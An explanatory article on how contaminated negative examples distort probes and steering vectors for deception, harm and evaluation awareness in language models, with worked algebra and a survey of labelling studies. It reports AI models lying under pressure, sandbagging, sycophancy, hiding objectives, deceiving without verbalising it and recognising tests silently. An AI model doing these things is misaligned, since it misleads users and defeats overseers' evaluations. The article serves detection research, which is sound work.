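# Contaminated contrast sets when locating deception, harm and other safety concepts in language model activations

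## What is a contrast set, and what does it mean for one to be contaminated?

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text it processes. Much work in AI safety rests on the hypothesis that concepts such as deception or harm correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that activations from text showing the concept lie further along the direction than activations from text without it. To find such a direction, researchers usually run the model on examples that show the concept and on examples they take to lack it, then measure how the activations differ. The second group of examples, used as negatives, is the contrast set.

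A contrast set is meant to exclude the concept, but it often contains some examples of it. A collection of ordinary model answers may include deceptive ones that nobody recognised, and a sample of user requests may include harmful ones. Such a set is contaminated, and a direction estimated from it separates the concept from a mixture that includes some of the same concept.

Researchers use concept directions both to detect behaviour and to change it. A probe is a small classifier that they train on activations to detect a concept. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and its weights give a concept direction. A steering vector is a concept direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write this as h ← h + αv,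 where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α sets how far the activation moves. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

### Deceptive answers against honest ones

Deception detection is the running example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, using roughly 200 short factual statements. The model processed each statement twice, once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the statement as though the model had written it, and discarded the activations on its last five tokens. In a statement about the blue whale, for example, the remaining activations come from before the point where the statement becomes true or false. The statement is the same in both versions,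 so any difference in its activations comes from the instruction. The activations under the deceptive instruction are the positives, and those under the honest instruction are the contrast set.

The simplest way to get a direction from two such sets is the difference of means. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, give the formula in its usual form:

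v = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(p)

The first sum runs over the prompts p in D₊, the positives, and the second over those in D₋, the contrast set. Here a(p) is the activation on prompt p, and |D| is the number of prompts in a set. Subtracting the two averages cancels whatever they share, such as the subject matter of the facts, and leaves all their differences in v, including any that have nothing to do with deception.

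Natarajan and colleagues used logistic regression instead. It gives each activation a the probability σ(b + w·a) of being a positive example, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the predicted classes and serves as the concept direction. Both methods treat the labels as correct.

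### Where the negatives come from

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a contrast set contrastive when its negatives are the opposite of its positives, as honest answers are of deceptive ones. Their own example sets safe coding prompts against malicious ones. For some of the seventeen concepts in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the negatives are passages from the opposite pole, which the paper notes still express the concept. A text about scrupulous honesty, for example, is about honesty and lying. A direction from such a set distinguishes the two poles but may do poorly at distinguishing either from unrelated text.

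Many studies draw the negatives at random. This practice is older than language-model steering. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are used to look for a concept such as "stripes" inside a classifier. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes the standard method, which trains a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from examples picked uniformly from the training data. Some of the images picked this way will contain stripes. Kim's group also proposed using contrary concepts as negatives, but Wenkmann and Garreau prefer random examples because they are easier to get. The image collection they cite has about 50 examples for a typical concept, while random images are available in any quantity.

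*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their benign training data include random coding and chat traffic from Google's users, along with harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attack requests. If that traffic included a real request for help with an attack, and no filter caught it, the request was used in training as a benign example.

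In what Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the random setting, any contexts without the concept can serve as negatives, and researchers often pick them at random. This is harmless in their theoretical model, where every context belongs to one known concept and the negatives can exclude the target. With real text, picking at random doesn't ensure that the concept is absent, so the risk of contamination depends on what the pool contains. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports vectors for single words, made by taking the activation on the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and subtracting the mean activation over other randomly chosen words. The experimenters know what each of these prompts is about, so the concept could enter the negatives unnoticed only through a closely related word, but nobody knows the contents of a day's user traffic that well.

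The remaining option is to subtract the mean activation over general text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* to steer stories towards genres such as fantasy, which has no obvious opposite. They reasoned that an activation consists of the target behaviour's direction, an offset common to all activations, and noise, and that the mean over a sample of general training text approximates the offset. Without the subtraction, the words most strongly associated with the fantasy, science-fiction and sports vectors were identical, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". The approximation is worse when the concept is more common in the general text.

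Venhoff and colleagues include the positives themselves in the contrast set. They used 500 reasoning chains in which GPT-4o had marked behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach for another. For each behaviour, D₊ held the chains with at least one passage marked for it, and D₋ was the full dataset. They describe this as a common heuristic for cases without matched counterexamples. The resulting vectors worked, so contamination does not by itself make a steering vector useless. For example, adding the backtracking vector produced more backtracking, and subtracting it produced less.

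If a concept occurs anywhere in the pool, a contrast set made of the whole dataset contains it, and a random sample probably does too. For example, if 1% of a large pool of answers is deceptive, a random sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance of including no deceptive answers. A larger sample makes the estimated direction vary less from one draw to the next, as Wenkmann and Garreau prove, but doesn't change the expected share of deceptive answers.

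### The contrast set as a mixture

Some vocabulary makes this precise. Labelled positives are examples that researchers know, or take, to show the concept. Hidden positives are examples in the contrast set that show it too, although the analysis treats them as negatives. The contamination rate π is the fraction of the contrast set that consists of hidden positives. The activations in the contrast set then follow a mixture:

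contrast set = (1 − π) × true negatives + π × hidden positives

The same equation holds for the averages. A difference of means therefore subtracts the average of a mix of true negatives and hidden positives, rather than the average of the true negatives alone. This can shorten the resulting direction and can also turn it, depending on what the hidden positives look like.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and reviewers recognise 60 of the deceptive ones. If the other 940 answers become the contrast set, it contains the 40 deceptive answers that reviewers missed, and π is 40/940, or about 4%. If the contrast set is all 1,000 answers, the 60 recognised answers are on both sides of the subtraction, and π is 10%. A fresh random sample from the same source would also have π near 10%, unless someone screened it first.

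These figures depend on how "deceptive" is defined. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to achieve some outcome. They doubt that many existing test cases qualify. In one, from a benchmark called MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret-service agent who must conceal a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. The answer would be scored as dishonest on MASK, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. In a contrast set, the same answer would be a hidden positive under a broad definition of deception and a true negative under a narrow one, so a value of π is hard to interpret unless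 the researcher states which definition applies.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of data since the early 2000s as positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. In PU learning, a classifier is trained on labelled positives and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives, without confirmed negatives. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, so a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. Similarly, an unlabelled example may be a negative or a positive that the labelling process missed.

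Ordinary probe training ignores the possibility that an unlabelled example is positive. Bekker and Davis call the belief that every unlabelled example is negative the simplest and most naive assumption, and say that it plainly fails but remains popular because it lets people use standard methods. Tanaka, Ikami and Aizawa (2021), in *A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels*, describe the same problem as label noise. If all the unlabelled data are labelled negative, the fraction labelled wrongly is π, the share of positives among them. All of these errors are positives labelled as negative.

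To do better, a method needs some assumption about how the labelled positives came to have their labels. Elkan and Noto formalised the most common one, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) recounts. Under SCAR, short for "selected completely at random", every positive has the same chance c of receiving a label:

Pr(labelled | positive, x) = c for every x

Here x stands for an example's features, such as its activation. Under SCAR, the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so the hidden ones look the same on average. In the example of 1,000 answers, SCAR would hold if the reviewers checked only 600 answers, chosen at random, and found every deceptive answer among them. The 40 deceptive answers they didn't review would differ from the 60 they found only by chance.

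Selection bias means that some kinds of positive are more likely to be labelled than others. The PU literature usually models it with a weaker assumption than SCAR, "selected at random" (SAR), under which the chance of a label may vary with x. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) describes SCAR as PU learning without selection bias and SAR as PU learning with it. Suppose the reviewers read all 1,000 answers but call an answer deceptive only when the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that such labels mark all non-verbal deception as benign. The 60 labelled positives would then be cases where the model spelled out its intention, and the 40 hidden ones cases where it did not.

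A milder bias may be more common. Bekker and Davis describe settings where positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled, as when a disease with few symptoms goes undiagnosed. Reviewers probably miss misleading half-truths more often than flat lies.

PU researchers regard SCAR as a convenience. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls SAR much more realistic, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* says that real data often violate SCAR. Natarajan and colleagues' results give a reason to expect the same of deception data. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. On one part of MASK, the probe with generic honest and deceptive instructions reached an AUROC of 0.374, while the probe for lying under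 pressure reached 0.697. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers picked the best probe after seeing the test results, which inflates the second number. Still, the size of the gap suggests that different types of deception leave different traces in the activations. Labelled positives drawn from one type would then poorly represent hidden positives of another.

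Hammoudeh and Lowd, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, study the case where labelled positives may differ arbitrarily from the positives a classifier will later have to classify. They note that this problem has no solution without further assumptions. They assume that the negatives stay the same, and they also require a second unlabelled set.

### Faults that are not contamination

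The reverse error, negatives among the positives, needs separate treatment because PU learning assumes every labelled positive is genuine. It arises, for example, when researchers tell a model to lie, the model answers honestly, and they still put the answer in the deceptive set. Some datasets have errors in both directions. In the corpus behind *Geometric Evolution Maps*, about 72% of the pairs for "exfiltration" had their positive and negative labels swapped until the researchers corrected them and extracted the concept again. Each swapped pair puts a positive example in the contrast set and a negative example in the positive set. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) uses "corruption" for a wider range of faults, including examples of a second behaviour injected by an adversary.

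A confounder is a property other than the concept, such as topic or length, that differs between the two sets. It can mislead a probe even when every label is right. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes that detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In the standard test, the positives are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The sets therefore also differ in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven measures of position and length, without the model's activations, separated the sets with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. In applications seen during training, probes trained on such data flagged a median of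 80% of harmless moments that matched an attack in everything but the injection. Adding such matched negatives to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an attack, reduced this to 17%.

Correcting for hidden positives would not have achieved that, because the negatives were true negatives under the definition in use. But some of them came later in a conversation that had already included an injection, so they would be hidden positives for a probe meant to detect whether the agent has read injected text at any point.

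## Where do mislabelled negatives come from in safety data, and how common are they?

The negatives in a contrast set should lack the concept, but in safety data this is often hard to verify. A person can check that a photograph contains no cat by looking at it, but checking that a model's answer is honest requires knowing what the model believed when it answered and, under the definition of strategic deception, what it was trying to achieve. Often neither can be determined from the text. A false answer may be a sincere mistake, and a true answer may omit information that would have changed the reader's mind.

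Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. An observer who knows an agent's desires and actions can often infer its beliefs. Animals' desires are fairly easy to guess, so their actions reveal a good deal about their beliefs. A language model's desires, if it has any, are harder to guess, and in a plain conversation its only actions are statements. So when a model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, it isn't obvious which statement reflects its belief.

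### When an apparent lie is something else

Some deceptive behaviour is reflexive. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from animal research that runs from the stick insect, whose body misleads predators, through the opossum, which plays dead by instinct, to the poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. Only the poker player deceives strategically. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, since it may have learned a response to a cue without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can't distinguish reflexive from strategic deception using a single transcript, because they have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the audience believes.

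Role-play raises a different doubt about the labels. MASK, the honesty benchmark with the secret-service scenario, sets up each situation in a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in deployment, and compared the answers with those for prompts from real users of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Every model except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than the real prompts.

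The question itself may have made the model more likely to call a scenario implausible, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's likely author. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This supports the suspicion that models treat such scenarios as fiction, although a model that calls a scenario implausible when asked may not have assessed its plausibility while responding to it.

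An apparent lie can also be an awkward attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of the Harm Pressure test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and obeying the format, because a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to announce it.

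In the "You are Qwen" experiment, Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini's claims to be Qwen could serve as examples of deception only if it still believed that it was Gemini. The researchers conclude that the prompt probably changed this belief, in which case the claims were sincere. Gemini gave up the new identity only after extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to prompts resembling jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round a model's training). When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, telling the model to stop role-playing was enough. The same request almost always worked after MASK scenarios.

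All of these cases put doubtful examples among the positives, which is the reverse of contamination, but they can also affect the contrast set. If a researcher wants to detect every kind of misleading output but takes negatives from data labelled for strategic deception, the reflexive cases become positives mislabelled as negatives. If a prompt has changed what a model believes, an answer that matches its earlier belief is now knowingly false, but a procedure that compares the two contexts would label it honest.

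Labels remain uncertain even when a model has been trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise, and they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly denying. One model, trained to treat the user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender, still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations.

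A model's answers about itself are not reliable labels. Llama 3.3 70B, without any such training, gave answers admitting to each of four hidden traits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions Cooney and colleagues asked about that trait. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% or less. A version of Llama with a known hidden objective answered "no" to eight of the eleven questions where a truthful "yes" would have revealed that objective or the behaviour it produced. Those denials may be lies, or the model may be unable to report its own objective. Using such self-reports as labels would produce errors in both directions, and the false denials would go into the contrast set.

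### Deception that the labelling procedure misses

A labelling procedure can also miss a lie because it checks only part of an answer. MASK checks each answer against one statement. In a scenario from Smith and colleagues, a church has a rodent infestation and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model answered that they did, so MASK labelled the answer honest. But the answer also included invented reassurances, including a professional pest-control service and the claim that the problem was confined to areas away from the sanctuary.

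When the researchers used a language model to check whole transcripts, it frequently flagged lies in answers that MASK labelled honest, and on inspection the researchers often agreed that these were lies. They note that this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie. It matters more for anyone who uses the individual "honest" answers as negatives, because the mislabelled ones contain real lies about something the label didn't cover.

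Lies that depend on judgement are even harder to label. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* reports that the lies in a lie-detection contest often rested on factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. The organisers saw how a research agent could instead mislead through how it weighs evidence. Labelled positives will therefore tend to be checkable falsehoods, and slanted assessments will tend to stay in the contrast set.

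Labels taken from the chain of thought have the clearest bias. As in the earlier example of selection bias, they mark all unverbalised deception as benign. Explicit language about deceiving therefore appears in every labelled positive but in none of the deceptive examples mislabelled as benign, so a probe can separate the labelled positives from the contrast set by detecting that language alone.

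A test set with labels from the same source would not expose the error. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can use such labels to distinguish a deception detector from a detector of verbalised deception. Cooney and colleagues had a similar problem. They accepted a lie only if the chain of thought showed that the model believed otherwise, and they acknowledge that this favoured a detector that reads the chain of thought.

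No one has measured how often models deceive without verbalising it. Smith and colleagues considered chain-of-thought labels sound for the models of late 2025 because those models struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. The most sophisticated deception they knew of relied on verbalised reasoning, but they considered this weak evidence, since researchers may have no way of noticing deception that is not verbalised. They expect the labels to become less reliable if models can do more reasoning within a single pass through the network, encode their written reasoning, or stop reasoning in natural language.

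Rules for labelling unclear cases can add to the contamination. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), a language model monitor labels each answer based on the question, the reasoning, the answer and the correct response. It marks an answer as non-deceptive whenever the evidence is insufficient. This is a reasonable way to avoid false accusations, but it means the "non-deceptive" label covers both honest answers and answers with too little evidence to judge. On MASK, under a neutral instruction, the monitor flagged 27% of the answers from Qwen3-32B. A contrast set made from the other 73% would include both kinds.

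Asad and colleagues report that the monitor agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive answers. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are deceptive with the share of deceptive answers that the monitor flags; 1 is perfect.) But annotators who judge the written record can only catch mistakes visible in it, so the score gives little information about unverbalised deception.

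### How many labels change on a second look

The largest recent check of deception labels is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Some settings use factual questions or role-play from MASK. Others elicit sandbagging, where a model underperforms deliberately or denies an ability, or sycophancy, where it adopts a user's mistaken opinion.

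The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to record what it apparently believes, then ask again under pressure. In one case, the model plays a family's press representative and is asked about a relative's criminal conviction. If the second answer contradicts the first, it becomes a candidate lie. GPT-5 then judges the case with access to the correct answer and other background information. This review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message.

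Neither figure is a value of π, because labels can change in either direction. Suppose a dataset has 50 answers labelled as lies and a contrast set of 50 labelled honest, and a judge changes 25 of the 100 labels. By the judge's labels, the contrast set contained no lies (π = 0%) if all 25 changed from "lie" to "honest", and was half lies (π = 50%) if all 25 changed from "honest" to "lie".

Hopkins and colleagues found that the label changes were concentrated in sycophancy and self-sycophancy, where many of the errors were false positives. Adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes shifts a model's answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it. The original labelling counted every shift towards the opinion as sycophancy, including random ones, which put negatives among the positives. The researchers don't say how many of the remaining label changes went in each direction.

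The second check has its own weaknesses. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator, one of the researchers, on all ten sycophancy examples they both judged, eight of ten factual ones and six of ten from games. With so few examples, eight agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. GPT-5 was also instructed to prefer "not a lie" when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, so it could excuse invented details like those in the church example. People disagree about whether sycophancy is lying. If it counts as deception, any sycophantic answer that GPT-5 relabelled as honest is a mislabelled negative in the corrected data.

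The researchers used the data to train lie detectors by fine-tuning versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer whether the assistant had lied, rather than by training probes on activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap, two of which involve bad labels. Some labelled lies may be reflexive, so that a detector trained on sycophancy learns to recognise agreement. In others, the pressure may have changed the model's beliefs, so that the detector learns to recognise a change of context. The third explanation, which could hold even with perfect labels, is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In one setting, a star next to an option leads the model to choose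 it, and the model then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If it can't tell that the star mattered, it is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and training can't teach it to report what it can't detect. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves, which fits this account, but the researchers did not test the mechanism. The weak transfer is therefore poor evidence of how contaminated the labels were.

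Deception labels can also depend on an answer key, which may itself contain errors. A later version of Harm Pressure uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and treats a model as lying if it answers correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly under a harmful one. In a smaller audit, Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual training to refuse check the WMDP answer key. It judged the marked answer wrong for 20% of questions, found several acceptable answers or an ambiguity in 8%, and found no correct answer in 2%. Manual spot checks suggested a comparably high error rate.

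In the examples that Llama 3.3 70B produced for Harm Pressure, the checker disputed the answer key for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. A wrong key doesn't show whether the model lied, since that depends on what the model believed, so the 13% isn't π either. We would expect the higher figure among the lies if some "liars" had merely switched to a better answer. Quality also varies between datasets made the same way. In a separate version for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the checker found 15 questions potentially ambiguous but called only one label plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues disagreed with it about that label.

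### Harmful requests in data presumed harmless

Researchers often take harmless examples from large collections that nobody has read in full, so some harmful requests may be mislabelled, even though harm looks easier to label than deception. A request to make a weapon, for example, is usually recognisable from its text. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 4,950 harmful requests and 6,000 presumed harmless examples. Half of the harmless examples are a random sample from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by people. The other half are a filtered sample from OpenAssistant, a collection of annotated conversations.

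General instruction datasets aren't meant as a source of harmful requests, but they do contain sensitive material. The clearest measurement is for Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) searched Alpaca for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples, about 3.7% of the total. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 110. This is only a rough guide to π, because "safety-related" is broader than "harmful", so some of the matches are probably innocent, and the search would have missed harmful requests that used none of the phrases.

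Chat logs are riskier because their users choose what to ask. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used collection, came from public websites where people could try out and compare language models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which examined the 777,453 English conversations, reports that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated at the start of such sessions. If so, a contrast set made of opening messages would be more contaminated than one drawn from whole conversations.

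An automatic filter removes part of this material. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) found OpenAI's moderation tool accurate on highly toxic content, but a manual reading of sample conversations turned up many potentially harmful ones that the tool had not flagged. The paper uses 110 toxic messages that the tool missed as a test for other moderation systems. These messages were chosen deliberately, so their number can't be used to estimate a rate, but they indicate that the positives that survive filtering are less blatant. Filtering therefore lowers π but makes the remaining hidden positives less like the labelled ones.

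The tool also rates some non-toxic messages as toxic. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) gives the example of "how can I remove these children?". The share of requests the tool flags can therefore be higher or lower than the share that are harmful.

The kind of harm also matters. *WildChat* (2024) ran two toxicity detectors on a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found higher rates of toxic content than in Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant or LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's detector classed 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual. The harmful requests in *SafeThinker* cover categories such as illegal acts, hate speech and physical harm. If a researcher combined positives like those with a contrast set from WildChat, most of the hidden positives that OpenAI's detector can recognise would be sexual, a category that is rare or absent among the labelled positives. The rate may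 be much lower for a narrower concept. For a probe that detects cyberattack requests, like the Gemini probes described earlier, sexual messages are true negatives, so general toxicity rates are a poor guide to how many cyberattack requests are in its benign traffic.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to their behaviour in use. Researchers who look for this evaluation awareness in activations need examples without it. They can use real conversations, assuming the model takes them as real, or tests in which the model never mentions being tested.

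Labelling evaluation awareness by what the model writes can leave positives among the negatives, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalised awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to write anything acknowledging it. Such labels miss all of these cases by definition, just as chain-of-thought labels miss unverbalised deception.

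Some models rarely express awareness that they are being evaluated. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave 1,000 MASK prompts to six openly available models, three times each. A language-model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The judge was told to choose the lower score when uncertain, which is another rule that pushes doubtful cases towards the negative label.

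Heidari and colleagues also built a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a real user and one announcing an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the direction separated WildChat conversations from MASK prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a prompt's position along it was almost unrelated to the judge's score, with a correlation below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer. Models may often recognise a test without saying so, but the direction may instead partly track how test prompts are written, so these results alone don't show how often unstated recognition occurs.

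Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to one. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions are scored by how well they allow the activation to be reconstructed, which favours those that contain more of its information. Anthropic's researchers then looked for descriptions indicating that Claude suspected it was being tested.

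In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, such descriptions appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced a suspicion. They appeared 26% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. If the descriptions are right, a contrast set made of silent responses to the destructive-coding test would have a π of about 16%, and one made of real conversations would have a π below 1%.

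These are the most direct estimates of π for any of the concepts here, but they depend on a method that can be wrong. Anthropic reports that the descriptions sometimes invent details of the text, and that errors about a model's reasoning are harder to catch. Nobody has an independent record of what Claude suspected. The low rate for real conversations may not hold for every chat log. For example, LMSYS-Chat-1M would be a risky source of "untested" examples, since many of its users were testing models.

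The table sets out the sources of contamination and what researchers have measured for each.

| Source of contamination | Likely hidden positives | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer against a single statement, as in MASK | Answers that are truthful on that statement and false on another | None; reported as frequent |
| Taking deception labels from the chain of thought | Deception that the model did not verbalise | None |
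| Treating unclear cases as negative | Subtle or poorly documented deception | None |
| Comparing answers with and without pressure | Lies that both the comparison and the judge missed | About 25% of labels changed, 46% for self-sycophancy; many were false positives, so not π |
| Errors in the answer key, as in Harm Pressure | Knowingly false answers that match a wrong key | Key disputed for 13% of "honest" examples; not π |
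| Using instruction data as harmless | Harmful requests among general instructions | About 3.7% of Alpaca is safety-related, by phrase matching |
| Using filtered chat logs as harmless | Less blatant harmful requests that the filter missed | None |
| Treating silence during a test as unawareness | Tests that the model recognised without saying so | 16% in a destructive-coding test and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, by natural language autoencoder |
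| Treating real conversations as free of test awareness | Ordinary requests that the model took for tests | Below 1%, by the same method |

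## When does contamination turn a concept direction, and when does it only shorten it?

If 16% of the examples in a contrast set are hidden positives, the resulting direction can be exactly right or badly wrong, depending on whether the hidden positives resemble the labelled ones. A few lines of algebra show why for the difference of means.

Let μP be the average activation of the labelled positives, μH that of the hidden positives and μN that of the true negatives. The contrast set is a mixture, so its average is (1 − π)μN + πμH, and the observed difference of means is

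d = μP − (1 − π)μN − πμH

Splitting μP into (1 − π)μP and πμP, and pairing each part with the matching average, gives

d = (1 − π)(μP − μN) + π(μP − μH)

A clean contrast set would have produced the vector μP − μN. The vector μP − μH runs from the mean of the hidden positives to the mean of the labelled ones, so it does not depend on the actual negatives.

Under SCAR, hidden and labelled positives have the same average, so μP − μH is zero and d = (1 − π)(μP − μN). The vector keeps its direction and loses a fraction π of its length. At a contamination rate of 16%, it would be 84% as long as the clean vector.

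Under selection bias, μP − μH contains whatever distinguishes the positives that were labelled positive from those that weren't. For example, if the labels mark all unverbalised deception as benign, μP − μH contains the difference between verbalised and unverbalised deception, so the observed vector partly measures how overt the deception is.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, one for deception and one for overtness. True negatives average (0, 0). Labelled positives are both deceptive and overt, and average (2, 2). The clean vector is the difference, (2, 2), at 45° to the deception axis. Now suppose hidden positives make up 30% of the contrast set.

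If the labelled positives average (2, 2) and the true negatives average (0, 0), the difference between them is (2, 2), a vector at 45°. If 30% of the contrast set is unlabelled positives that resemble the labelled ones, the contrast set averages (0.6, 0.6). Subtracting this from (2, 2) leaves (1.4, 1.4), which is 30% shorter but still at 45°.

If the contaminating examples are equally deceptive but not overt, they average (2, 0). The contrast set then averages (0.6, 0), and the observed vector is (1.4, 2). Its angle to the deception axis is now about 55°. Because the contrast set contains some deception but no overtness, subtracting it reduces only the deception component.

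Contamination accounts for only 10° of that angle. Cleaning the contrast set would not remove the other 45°, which was present even with perfect negatives because every labelled positive was overt.

The damage is also hard to see from the labelled positives. They score on average 2.83 above the true negatives along the clean vector and 2.79 along the contaminated one. The hidden positives drop more, from 1.41 to 1.15.

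A general formula for the turn helps to judge other cases. Let D be the length of the clean vector. Split μP − μH into a part of length a along the clean vector and a part of length b at right angles to it. (If the part along the clean vector points backwards, a is negative.) The contaminated vector then differs from the clean one by an angle θ, where

tan θ = πb / ((1 − π)D + πa)

In the example, D is 2.83 and a and b are both 1.41, so the vector turns by 10°. If reviewers miss 40 deceptive answers in a contrast set of 940, π is about 4%, and with the same averages the vector turns by about 1°. Low contamination rates therefore turn the vector very little unless the hidden positives differ from the labelled positives much more than the labelled positives differ from true negatives.

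The formula also shows that SCAR is a stricter assumption than is needed to preserve the direction. If the hidden positives are simply milder and average (1, 1), b is zero. The observed vector is then (1.7, 1.7), which has the right direction and is only 15% shorter than the true one. So a labelling process that misses the positives closest to the negatives doesn't turn the direction, provided that those positives are closer along the same line. Misleading half-truths may well break this condition by differing from flat lies in other ways too.

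### What a shorter vector does

Changing the length of the vector d doesn't affect the AUROC of a probe that scores activations by their position along d, because the probe still ranks them in the same order.

Length matters in steering because the model's activations move by αd. At π = 30% under SCAR, steering at strength α has the same effect as steering at 0.7α with the clean vector. Dividing α by 1 − π would correct this, but requires knowing π. Rescaling every vector to a standard length avoids the problem. Luikham (2026) did this when steering Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*.

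A smaller shift can have a larger effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified language model that, as the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than others. The researchers suggest there is a range of strengths at which the output leans towards the concept but has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens.

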